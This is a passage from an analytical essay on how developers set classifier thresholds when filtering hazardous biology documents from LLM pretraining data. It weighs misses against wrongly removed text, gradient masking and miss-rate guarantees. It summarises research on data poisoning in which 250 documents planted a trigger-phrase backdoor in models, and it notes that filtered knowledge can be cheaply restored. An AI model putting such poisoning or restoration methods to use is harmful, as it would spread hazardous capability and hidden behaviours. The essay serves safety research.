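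B is never the best choice on this saturating curve, whatever the full damage is worth, so the developer has to filter very hard or not at all. If the full damage is worth less than about 22 million benign documents, the developer should remove nothing. At 10 million, for example, no filter is best on this curve, although B is still best on the linear one. Between about 22 million and 146 million, C is best, and above that, it is best to discard the corpus. B becomes better than no filter only at about 148 million, long after C does.

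In the critical-number case, B works as well as C and keeps 7 million more benign documents. This depends on the critical number: only C would help if it were 300, and A would be enough if it were 3,000.

A developer who does not know the critical number can average over the possibilities. If every number up to 10,000 is equally likely, the expected damage from m misses is m ÷ 10,000 of the full amount, which is the linear curve again. If the number is probably small and follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, the expected damage is exactly the saturating curve. A developer who suspects that a handful of documents might be enough should therefore choose the same threshold as one who believes that damage saturates.

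The formula from the previous section, 1 ÷ (1 + R), does not work for the curved cases because R changes with the number of misses. In the saturating example with a full damage of 50 million, one more miss does as much damage as losing about 500,000 benign documents when there are no other misses, 184,000 when there are 100, and 3,400 when there are 500. At 2,000 misses, one more adds almost no damage. A developer who started with no filter and lowered the threshold step by step would therefore stop at once, which is another reason to compare total losses, as the table does.

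### How quickly misses undo a filter

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested what happens to a model when a filter misses part of its target. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on about 1.2 billion tokens of short children's stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the hazard. The Spanish stories were machine translations of the English ones, so the team knew the correct label of every story and could decide how many Spanish stories the filter would miss. They then measured the model's loss on Spanish, which is higher when the model predicts the text less accurately. A successful filter gives a high loss on Spanish and a low one on English.

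With perfect labels, ordinary filtering worked. But the loss on Spanish fell quickly once even a small share of the stories got past the filter, which means the model was learning the language anyway. This resembles the saturating curve more than the linear one.

Using Spanish probably made that result more likely, though. Spanish stories share common words and grammar, so a model can learn much of the language from a few of them. Instructions for a weapon may be less repetitive. Also, 1% of the Spanish text was about 7 million tokens, and 500 missed documents would usually contain fewer. The experimenters chose the share that went undiscovered, whereas a real classifier misses the documents it scores as least hazardous. The model might learn less from those documents, or they might be dangerous texts in unusual wording.

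The team's second experiment used real text and a real classifier. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens according to Wikipedia's topic labels. A weak filter removed the articles labelled as biology. A strict one also removed those labelled as medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which were likely to contain some biology too. To make the losses easier to interpret, the team converted each into the amount of computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

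| Reduction in equivalent training computation | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95–96% | 95–96% | 99% |
| Related subjects | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

A negative number means the model improved, because it spent the computation on other articles instead. With either filter, the model knew only as much biology as an unfiltered model would after at most 5% of its training. Ordinary filtering did much better here than the bilingual experiment might suggest, even though the weak filter left in biology that appeared in other articles. The strict filter removed hardly any more biology knowledge and made the model much worse at related subjects. Shilov and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on these results, because large models learn from fewer examples and loss is only a proxy for dangerous ability.

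### Gradient masking

The last column of that table belongs to a method that Shilov and colleagues propose as an alternative to filtering. A model learns from a piece of text through its gradient, a list that gives the size and direction of the adjustment to each parameter. Gradient masking sets part of that list to zero, so that the text changes only some of the parameters. The developer reserves a small part of the model for the hazard and treats the training text in three ways:

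- Text labelled hazardous adjusts only the reserved part.
- Text that is confidently labelled benign trains the model with the reserved part switched off, so that the rest learns to work alone.
- All other text, including any misses, trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, and the knowledge stored there disappears. In the bilingual model, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer.

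When the filter misses a Spanish story, training on it still mostly adjusts the parameters in the reserved part. Nothing forces this, but that part has already specialised in Spanish. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring the adjustments directly. When the developer deletes the reserved part, the model therefore also loses much of what it learned from the missed stories.

In one run, the team left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, undetected. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the missed text had less than 1% of its normal effect.

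Shilov and colleagues call this ratio "leakage". It measures how much effect the missed text has, and for ordinary filtering it is 1 by definition. Residual leakage is the amount of missed text, which was still 144 million tokens in that run. With up to 40% of the Spanish undiscovered, the ratio stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 in the largest bilingual model, and it was lower in larger models.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage with a related method and more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When half the training text had no labels, a filtered model of 800 million parameters predicted the excluded subjects as well as an unfiltered model did after 85% of its training. A model trained with the paper's method, which stores each subject in a removable module,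 predicted them only as well as the unfiltered model did after 60%. The model still learned a good deal from the missed documents, so the near-complete absorption in the bilingual experiment may not carry over to harder material.

Masking reduces the harm from each missed document, which would justify a higher threshold. It helps less with benign documents wrongly labeled hazardous, because they train the part of the model that the developer later deletes. Masking also slows learning. In the bilingual experiment with 1% of the Spanish undiscovered, the masked model's English at the end of training was about as good as the filtered model's English 80% of the way through. If a classifier caught every hazardous document, masking would remove the hazard no better than filtering.

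The knowledge was also hard to restore. When the team retrained the Wikipedia models on biology, the masked model and the strictly filtered one each needed about 92 million tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model, while a model treated with a standard unlearning method needed 13 million. But Shilov and colleagues trained only models that are tiny by current standards, and neither they nor Roland and colleagues tested for dangerous abilities.

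### Whether a few documents are enough

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence for a critical number. Gu and colleagues mixed short biographies of invented people into ordinary web text and tested the trained models on details such as birthplaces. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the details when biographies made up 30% or less of the training text, but about 80% of them when biographies made up 40%. Below the critical share, more training barely helped. A smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still learned almost none of them. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training uses that capacity for whatever most improves the model's predictions overall.

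For a hazard filter, the critical quantity would be how often a particular fact appears. Some facts are harder to learn than others, so a corpus with many hazardous facts would cross many critical points, and its total damage curve would be smoother than the step in the table. Gu and colleagues expect the same smoothing in real data.

Larger models seem able to learn from rarer examples. In the biography experiments, a model ten times larger could learn a fact that appeared about one-fourteenth as often. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. 100 documents were not enough. The two results are roughly compatible, because developers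 usually give a model ten times larger about ten times as much text, so the same number of documents makes up one-tenth as large a share of it.

If this holds for hazardous knowledge, the developer of a larger model cannot rely on a bigger corpus to dilute the missed documents. At a constant miss rate, a corpus ten times larger would contain ten times as many of them, so the same rate would be more dangerous. Keeping their number down would require a more accurate classifier or a lower threshold.

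But the behaviour taught by poisoning is unusually easy to learn. Souly and colleagues wrote all 250 documents to teach a model to produce gibberish when a certain phrase appears. Their other experiments taught similarly simple reactions, and the team leaves open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. A laboratory procedure has many parts for a model to learn, and missed documents were not written to train one. 250 is therefore a poor estimate of the critical number for weapons knowledge, which could be much higher. It could also be lower, because a model trained on a lot of ordinary biology may need only a few missing details.

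Larger models also benefit more from complete filtering. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with size. They attribute this to large models learning the details of a subject, which they can't get from other text, while small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text. Every document in the experiment was accurately labeled, so the result may not hold for a filter that misses some documents. A later section describes Rathi and Radford's experiment with wrong labels, which is relevant to that case.

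### Documents of unequal severity

In Righetti's model, when AI already helps with laboratory work and planning, its help in finding a suitable virus raises expected deaths from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. He also reports that experts think of the obstacles to an attack as layers, so removing several can have a multiplied effect. The harm from missing a document about one obstacle therefore depends on what the AI model has learned about the others.

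The average harm per missed document is still usable if the filter misses mild and severe documents in the same proportion. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 hazardous documents are each 100 times as harmful as each of the rest, and that threshold A misses 2,000 documents. If 20 of these are severe, the proportional share, the total harm equals that of 3,980 mild documents. At the same recall, the total is 2,000 if the filter catches all the severe documents and 11,900, almost six times as much, if it misses all 100.

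A developer can reduce this problem by having experts grade a sample of hazardous documents and weighting each miss by its grade. The grades would still be judgements, but experts can compare two documents more easily than they can estimate how many deaths either would cause. The developer could then train a classifier to recognise the worst documents and give it a lower threshold, without being as strict with every article that mentions a pathogen.

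## What a removed benign document costs

The cost ratio also depends on how much a false removal harms the model. When a filter discards a benign document, the model has slightly less text to learn from and may miss knowledge that few other documents contain. The loss of text is usually tiny and about the same for a recipe as for a paper on hepatitis. The loss of knowledge is close to zero for the recipe but can be large for the paper.

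### Replacing and repeating the lost text

A developer with more text than the training run needs can fill the gap with other documents. Removing a benign document then loses only the difference in usefulness between it and its replacement. O'Brien and colleagues did this in the last phase of training. Their replacements contained enough technical terms to need review but had passed the classifier, so the share of scientific text stayed about the same. Computer code is another source of spare text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that mixing in Python code could help as much as doubling the number of training tokens, even on tests of ordinary language.

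A developer without spare text can repeat text that passed the filter. In the main phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models made slightly more than one full pass, or epoch, through their training text to match the unfiltered model's token count.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how much repetition costs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. The team summarised its results in a formula for effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful:

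effective tokens = U + U × R\* × (1 − exp(−r ÷ R\*))

Here U is the number of different tokens, r is the number of extra epochs, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. With one extra epoch, each repeated token is worth 97% as much as a fresh one under the formula.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of a repeated token directly by comparing each model trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Tokens in later epochs were worth less, especially when the model had little text for its size.

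### What losing 1% or 8% of the text costs

Thresholds B and C discard about 1% and 8% of the invented corpus. If a repeated token is worth v of a fresh one, the developer needs 1 ÷ v repeated tokens to make up for each lost token. For a model of fixed size, computation rises in proportion to the number of tokens, so

extra computation = share removed × (1 ÷ v − 1)

| Value of a repeated token | Extra computation at B (1% removed) | Extra computation at C (8% removed) |
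|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (as good as fresh text) | none | none |
| 0.97 (Muennighoff and colleagues' formula) | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| 0.87 (the lowest value in Chai and Xiong's range) | 0.15% | 1.2% |

The developer could also keep the computation fixed and accept a slightly worse model. Chai and Xiong trained models on data in which half of the tokens came from text that appeared twice. This raised the loss, the number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of text, by at most 0.004 bits per byte. At threshold C, only 16% of the tokens would come from text that appears twice. By their fitted rule, the loss would rise by about 0.001 at C and 0.0001 at B. Both figures are below 0.002, the smallest difference their main experiment could detect.

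How a developer repeats text also matters. Chai and Xiong found that repeating a block of text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing the repeats out. Repeating many documents once was better than repeating a few often, and repetition did less harm with prose than with code.

At the lowest value in the table, a false removal costs only 15% of the price of training on one document. If training on the 100 million documents of the invented corpus cost $10 million, or 10 cents each, a false removal would cost 1.5 cents. A benign document can be worth the $10 or $1,000 assumed in the previous section only if it contains knowledge that the model would otherwise lack.

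The price is as low as 1.5 cents only while the filter removes a small share of the text. If it stayed that low at every threshold, the earlier arithmetic would seem to justify discarding the whole corpus. After removing 80% of the text, the developer would have to train on the rest five times. Chai and Xiong found that at about this number of passes, for a model with 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average. The developer should therefore recalculate the price at each candidate threshold.

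### When text is scarce

Text is likely to become scarcer relative to computing power. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that web data grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect developers to respond by training for several epochs.

Removing documents harms the model more when the developer already repeats all of its data. Chai and Xiong's formula predicts that, for a model with 20 training tokens per parameter, removing 8% of the text raises the loss by about 0.003 bits per byte if the developer was already making four passes over the data, and by about 0.013 if it was making eight. These figures come from small models trained without weight decay, a common technique that makes repetition less damaging.

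Larger models stop benefiting from repetition sooner if the amount of text stays the same. With a billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong got the best results after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters, but after about four for a model with 2 billion parameters.

The loss would affect a developer with unlimited computing power most. In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, repeated text is never worth more than 16 times its number of unique tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes this limit as a ceiling on effective data. Removing 8% of the text lowers the ceiling by 8%, and extra computation cannot raise it. Better training methods can compensate, though. Xu and colleagues estimate that their method for reducing overfitting is worth about 1.3 times as much unique text, a gain far larger than the loss from threshold C.

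A single subject can be scarce even when general text is plentiful. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* lists medical text among the kinds that are acutely scarce. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) calls the combination of one scarce subject and plentiful other text under-explored. This is usually the situation when a hazard filter is applied, because most of the documents it removes come from a few technical subjects.

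### Losses close to the hazard

In the repetition experiments, the text left out resembled the text that remained. A hazard filter removes documents because of their subject, so the rest of the corpus may not contain the same information. For example, if the filter removes papers on hepatitis B, training twice on a measles paper does not replace the information they contained.

O'Brien and colleagues published a small random sample of the documents their filter removed. It includes a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics, a news report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, and an article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. Losing the basketball article does a model little harm, but losing the hepatitis and antibiotics documents could matter to a doctor who uses the model, particularly if the filter also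 removed most others like them.

The total number of false removals does not show such a loss. If the invented corpus contained a million benign documents on virology and related subjects, and threshold C removed 60% of them, those 600,000 documents would be only 7.5% of C's false removals. But they would be most of what the model could have learned about those subjects.

The loss is also hard to see in average test scores. MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, covers 57 subjects. If a model's score in virology fell by 20 percentage points and nothing else changed, the average over subjects would fall by only 0.35 points. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology separately, using the high-school and college questions. But they left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap with their test of hazardous knowledge, so we can infer little from their result about what a virologist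 would lose.

Maiwald and colleagues' results show that an average can obscure a large loss in one area. They removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. For the largest model, the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements fell by 0.342 on proteins from the virus family that includes HIV, and by 0.124 on average across all 31 viral tests. Scores on the 186 non-viral tests barely changed, so an average over all the tests would have fallen by only about 0.02. The viral loss was intended, but a vaccine researcher might have needed those predictions.

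A developer can find such losses by comparing filtered and unfiltered models on individual subjects, such as virology, infectious disease, toxicology and vaccine design. For the most direct evidence, experts could pick several hundred benign documents that the filter discarded. The developer could keep these out of both models' training data and measure how much worse the filtered model predicts them. Small models would probably understate the loss, since Maiwald et al. and Roland et al. both found that the gap on removed subjects grows with model size.

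Removing benign documents affects toxicologists and cybersecurity defenders as well as doctors and vaccine researchers. Roland and colleagues point out that defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. Developers have little help in deciding which subjects these people can do without. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, and that some developers exclude viral data based on their best guess.

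### Different thresholds for different sources

The developer can include these losses by giving each kind of document a weight w, the number of ordinary web pages that would be an equal loss. If R is the number of ordinary pages that are as bad to lose as one miss, the cost ratio for that kind of document is R ÷ w. The formula for calibrated scores becomes

threshold = w ÷ (w + R)

With R at 1,000 and invented weights, it gives:

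| Source | Weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 1 | 0.001 |
| General biology | 10 | 0.01 |
| Virology and toxicology papers | 100 | 0.09 |

The filter would remove a virology paper only if it had at least a 9% chance of being hazardous, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary page. But a hazardous virology paper that the filter misses may also do more harm. If it did ten times as much, R would be 10,000 for that source and the threshold would fall to 1%. A developer who adjusts thresholds only for the benefits of benign documents would filter least strictly in the sources likely to contain the most harmful ones.

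If the scores are not calibrated, the developer can count errors within each source. For example, a source might contain 100,000 virology papers, 1,000 of them hazardous, and lowering the threshold might raise recall from 80% to 95% and the false-removal rate from 2% to 20%. The filter would then remove 150 more hazardous papers and 17,820 more benign ones, or about 119 benign papers for each hazardous one. If R is 1,000 and each benign paper has a weight of 1, the developer should lower the threshold. If the weight is 10, the developer loses the equivalent of about 1,190 ordinary pages for each additional hazardous paper removed, which is more than R, and should keep the higher threshold.

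O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer can vary their filter in a similar way, by dropping the classifier to make it stricter or adding stages to make it more precise. Errors also differ between sources. Most of the removed documents that the team examined from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably false removals. One was a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. A higher threshold might suit Stack Exchange even at a weight of 1.

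The weight given to a removed document should also depend on how much of its subject remains. If a thousand papers report the same facts, removing one takes almost no information out of the training data, but the facts are gone once the last of those papers is removed. The developer can record what share of each subject remains at each threshold and raise the weight as that share falls.

### Keeping part of a document

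Removing passages instead of whole documents reduces the harm from each error. Rathi and Radford found that removing passages did less damage to a model's knowledge of neighbouring biology for the same reduction in medical knowledge.

The developer can also rewrite documents. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn harmful web pages into more than 100 billion tokens of text that explains the subject and its dangers. In one example, the caption of a postcard showing a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.

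Rewriting a page this way works well when the harm lies in how the page presents its facts. In a weapons protocol, the facts themselves are dangerous, and the method was designed to preserve facts. A rewriter would have to remove the procedure and keep the surrounding science, and the developer would have to check the result. Altered text on a hazardous subject can also have unexpected effects. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote hazardous biology papers to contain false information, and training on the rewritten papers often improved their filtered models' scores on the test of hazardous knowledge. The team suspects that the papers helped the models guess answers.

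### A second model for vetted users

A developer can also restore the lost knowledge for the people who need it. The developer trains a public model on the filtered corpus, then trains a copy of it further on the removed documents mixed with ordinary text. Only users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked can use the copy.

The further training may be cheap. Maiwald and colleagues restored a filtered protein model's performance on viral proteins with less than $80 of computing, even at 3 billion parameters. The low cost makes filtering a weaker safeguard for an open-weight model, but it helps a developer who wants a second version. In a smaller model, restoring the viral knowledge slightly worsened performance on other proteins, which is a reason to mix ordinary text into the further training.

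Roland and colleagues consider separate models the gold standard for controlling access, but too expensive if the developer has to train each from scratch. Using removable modules, they produced five versions of a model with the computation of one training run. Because the modules can be combined, four of them allow 16 versions. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving an existing model's hazardous knowledge into added components and removing those components from the public version. Such methods can also slow general learning. Shilov and colleagues' gradient masking slowed it by 6%, several times the 1.2% that would be lost to repetition at threshold C.

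For models that stay on the developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement in which the provider keeps the removed documents in a database that the model searches only for trusted users. This could work because their filtered models could answer questions about hazardous biology when given the relevant passage.

A second model allows a stricter filter on the public model's training data. In the example, a virology paper has a weight of 100, of which 1 is its value as ordinary training text and 99 is its value to people who need the subject. If the second model restored 90% of the 99, the weight would fall to 10.9 and the threshold would fall from 0.09 to about 0.011.

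The objection is that the developer must now guard the second model. Someone could steal it, and a vetted user could misuse it, as the scientists Anthropic blocked may have been doing with Claude. The collection of removed documents needs protection too, because it has a much higher concentration of hazardous text than the original corpus.

Adding a second model that gives vetted users the filtered-out knowledge creates a risk that a single filtered model does not, so the developer should build it only if the benefit to those users exceeds the expected harm. The case for it is stronger when the alternative is one unfiltered model, because the developer would then have to guard the same knowledge in a model that everyone uses. A model with a few thousand known users is easier to monitor, and an attacker who gets past the filtered public model's refusals obtains less hazardous knowledge. For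 a developer that only publishes open-weight models, adding the second model also means running a guarded service for the first time.

Vetting will also leave out some people with a legitimate need. Pannu argues that legitimate researchers should have access to sensitive data, but not through anonymous downloads. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, complains that such schemes may favour selected institutions and leave other academics, including many in Brazil, with blanket refusals. The post concerns safeguards on a deployed model, but a second model would raise the same problem. If vetting returned only half the special value, the weight of a virology paper would fall to about 50 and the threshold to 0.048, so the public filter would have to stay more permissive for the people vetting excludes.

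## Setting a ceiling on misses or a budget for removal

The expected-cost rule needs a cost ratio, and the people who share a decision may never agree on one. The clinicians in Van Calster and colleagues' example gave ratios from 1.5 to 19 for an operation they knew well, and forecasts of the risk of a human-caused epidemic vary far more. A developer could pick a single ratio but may not need to. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that policymakers can choose sensibly while admitting a range of possibilities, and he calls exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude".

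One way around the disagreement is to limit one error and minimize the other within that limit. The limit can be a ceiling on the miss rate, such as 1%, or a budget for removal, such as 2% of the corpus. Another way is to keep the whole range of cost ratios that people find plausible and look for a threshold that does tolerably well across it.

### A ceiling on the miss rate

Statisticians call this use of a ceiling Neyman-Pearson classification, after the founders of a classical theory of hypothesis tests. Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, adapted it to classifiers that learn from examples. For a hazard filter, the rule picks the threshold with the fewest false removals among those that keep the miss rate at or below the ceiling. Because lowering a threshold can only add removals, this is the highest threshold that meets the ceiling. In the invented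 corpus, a ceiling of 1% selects threshold C, which misses exactly 1% of the hazardous documents.

Scott and Nowak point out that the rule doesn't require a weight for each type of error or the prevalence of hazardous documents. A developer can't estimate that prevalence from a training sample in which hazardous documents are overrepresented.

However, the developer knows only the miss rate on a labelled sample, not the true rate. If they choose the highest threshold that keeps the sample's miss rate at or below 1%, the true rate is about as likely to be above 1% as below it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this method on 1,000 simulated data sets with a ceiling of 5%, and only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below the ceiling. Cross-validation, which averages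 the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

Their remedy leaves a margin for bad luck. For a hazard filter, the steps are:

1. Choose the ceiling α and the acceptable chance δ that the true miss rate exceeds it, for example 1% and 5%.
2. Set aside n labelled hazardous documents that played no part in training the classifier.
3. Score these documents and rank them from lowest to highest.
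4. Find the largest number m for which a filter with a true miss rate of exactly α would have at most a δ chance of missing m or fewer of the n documents.
5. Set the threshold just below the score of document m + 1 from the bottom, so that the filter misses m documents in the sample.

Step 4 uses the binomial formula:

sum from i = 0 to m of (n choose i) × α^i × (1 − α)^(n − i) ≤ δ

The strictest choice is m = 0, with the threshold just below the lowest score in the sample. A filter that misses 1% of hazardous documents would catch all n hazardous documents in the sample with probability 0.99^n. This probability is at most 5% when n is at least log 0.05 ÷ log 0.99, which is about 298.1. The developer therefore needs at least 299 labelled hazardous documents. With fewer, the method cannot give the guarantee at any threshold.

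Those 299 documents must be a random sample of the hazardous documents in the corpus, because Tong and colleagues assume that the labelled examples and the future ones come from the same distribution. If 1 in 10,000 documents is hazardous, finding 299 by random sampling means checking about 3 million. Collecting well-known dangerous papers would be easier, but the guarantee would then apply only to papers like those.

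Other fields have the same shortage. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, describe a lung cancer data set with only 31 patients of the rarer type, but a 5% ceiling at 95% confidence requires at least 59. They avoid this minimum by assuming that the measurements in each class follow a bell curve. This is risky for a hazard filter, because the threshold would depend on the assumed distribution of scores for the lowest-scoring hazardous documents, which are the unusual ones that the classifier handles worst.

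With exactly 299 documents, the threshold depends entirely on the lowest-scoring one. The true miss rate averages 1 in 300, a third of the ceiling, so the filter is usually stricter than the developer asked for. If that one document is a harmless article mislabelled as hazardous, the threshold could fall far and the filter would discard much more text. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) confirms that wrong labels can make the method too conservative, and adjusts the rank in step 5 to correct for them.

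### A guarantee that holds only on average

Conformal risk control needs fewer labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the threshold so that the average miss rate, over all the samples the developer might have drawn, is no higher than the ceiling. With m misses among n labelled hazardous documents, the condition is

(m + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next hazardous document as a miss, to be safe. A 1% ceiling now requires only 99 documents.

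| Labelled hazardous documents | Misses allowed for 95% confidence | Misses allowed for control on average |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | no valid threshold | 0 |
| 299 | 0 | 2 |
| 473 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 9 |

The lower requirement gives a weaker guarantee. With 99 documents and no misses among them, there is a 37% chance (0.99^99) that the true miss rate is above 1%. In an experiment on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a ceiling of 10% and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded the ceiling.

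*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares the two guarantees for monitors of language models and suggests the high-confidence one when a single violation would have serious consequences and enough labelled data exist. A developer who filters a corpus once and trains one large model on it is in this position, because a guarantee that holds on average across possible filters may not hold for the one they built.

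Conformal risk control also lets a developer give severe documents more weight, because it works for any bounded loss that never rises as the filter gets stricter. This weighting requires more labels. If a severe document counts 100 times as much as a mild one and 1% of the hazardous documents are severe, keeping the average missed harm below 1% of the total takes about 5,000 labelled documents instead of 99.

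### A budget for removal

A removal budget is much easier to apply. The developer ranks the corpus by score and removes documents from the top until 2% are gone. This requires no labeled examples of hazardous documents, and the developer can immediately check whether the removals are within the budget. Scott and Nowak give the example of a network intrusion detector, which could flag as many events as the staff have time to inspect. In the invented corpus, a budget of 2% allows 2 million removals. B removes about 1 million documents and C about 8 million, so of the three thresholds, B is the strictest that fits the budget.

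The staff in that example have a real limit. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes decisions that compete for a fixed quota, such as who gets an intensive care bed, from decisions that can be made one at a time. Filtering is usually the second kind, because removing one document doesn't stop the developer from removing another. Unless the corpus is barely large enough for the training run, a 2% budget is a convention, and repeating text does little harm to training, which suggests that the developer could often remove more.

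A percentage is also easy to manipulate. If the developer added 400 million cooking recipes to the invented corpus, the 2% budget would rise to 10 million documents. The recipes would score low, so nearly all the extra removals would come from the original text, and C would fit within the budget. Adding a large collection of virology papers has the opposite effect. More documents score high, so the threshold for the top 2% rises just as the corpus becomes more dangerous. A separate budget for each source would prevent both problems, and weighting the documents would keep a hepatitis study from counting the same as a basketball report.

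A developer can instead cap the false-removal rate, using labelled benign documents, which are plentiful. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of cap to classifiers that detect phishing emails. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the method cut the false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. The language models prompted for scores gave only 10 or 11 different values. A hazard filter with such coarse scores may have no threshold that comes close to a 2% budget, because lowering the threshold by one step could take removals from well below the budget to well above it.

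### Redwood's limit on lost quality

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, set a limit on the damage itself. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system that continued short pieces of fan fiction without injuring any character. One model wrote possible next sentences and a classifier rejected those it scored as describing an injury, so the filter applied to the model's output rather than its training data.

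The team first decided how much quality loss it would accept. Human raters compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, and a preference rate of 50% meant the filter did no damage. The team then chose the lowest threshold at which the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for this rate stayed above 48%.

The resulting thresholds were between 0.0017 and 0.0021. On new test data, the classifiers missed two or three of 2,447 injurious examples and wrongly rejected about 25% of the harmless ones. Filtering could be this strict because the model wrote another sentence after each rejection, and one harmless continuation of a story is about as good as another. A pretraining filter with the same false-removal rate would discard about 25 million benign documents from the invented corpus, and a model could not replace the laboratory results in them. Ziegler and colleagues leave it to future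 work to test whether such strict thresholds would also preserve quality on open-ended writing tasks.

Other developers can still use the confidence interval as Redwood did, by requiring its lower end to stay at or above a limit, which Redwood set at 48%. A small test gives a wider interval, whose lower end is more likely to fall below the limit, so the developer has to filter less until it has better evidence. Chen and colleagues' standard, no significant loss of harmless abilities, would have the opposite effect if used as a rule. A developer with a small test could filter more, because small tests rarely find significant differences. Nothing in the experiment shows why the limit should be 48% rather than 45%, so the developer still has to decide how much quality is worth losing.

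### The cost ratio behind each limit

Every limit implies a range of cost ratios. Moving from B to C adds about 17,500 false removals for each additional hazardous document caught. A developer who accepts C because of a 1% ceiling on misses is acting as if a miss were at least 17,500 times as bad as a false removal. A developer who stops at B because of a 2% removal budget is acting as if the ratio were no higher than 17,500. No threshold in the example satisfies both limits, so a company that adopted both would have to go back to debating the ratio.

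The implied ratio also changes with facts unrelated to harm. If the corpus held 1,000 hazardous documents instead of 10,000, a 1% ceiling would still lead to C, but catching each additional hazardous document would mean removing 175,000 benign ones. If it held a million, each additional catch would mean removing only about 170. The rule doesn't depend on prevalence, which helps when the developer doesn't know how common hazards are. But it also means that the developer may remove a thousand times as many benign documents for the same catch without noticing.

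When the classifier improves, the whole gain goes to keeping more benign text under a ceiling on misses, and to catching more hazards under a removal budget. A developer who instead weighed misses against wrongly removed benign text at a fixed ratio would divide the gain between the two.

Tong, Xia and colleagues consider a ceiling the more natural choice when people cannot agree on costs, or when they find it morally unacceptable to weigh costs against benefits at all, as in some medical diagnoses. The first reason is sound, since a committee may well agree on "no more than 1%" when it could not agree on how much a life is worth. The second is weaker, because anyone who chooses 1% over 0.1% has still accepted additional misses in order to keep something else, even if they don't state the trade-off.

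In practice, the ceiling may be chosen using the trade-off between misses and false alarms that it was supposed to replace. Tong and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of mass killings by governments, with 60 cases among 6,365 observations. Their graphs suggested a ceiling of 20% on missed cases if political scientists wanted a false-alarm rate of at most 40%. That ceiling was based on what the classifier could achieve with an acceptable number of false alarms, not on an argument that missing one mass killing in five was tolerable.

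A ceiling is easier to justify if damage begins only above a critical number of misses, as in one of the damage curves described earlier. The ceiling should then limit the number of misses rather than the miss rate, because a developer can lower the rate without preventing any misses. Suppose the developer widened its definition of "hazardous" to include 40,000 blatant documents that the filter always catches. Threshold B would still miss the same 500 documents, but these would now be 1% of 50,000 and meet the ceiling. Someone other than the filter's makers should therefore set the definition and draw the labelled sample. A later section considers how a tolerable level of harm could be chosen.

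### Minimax regret

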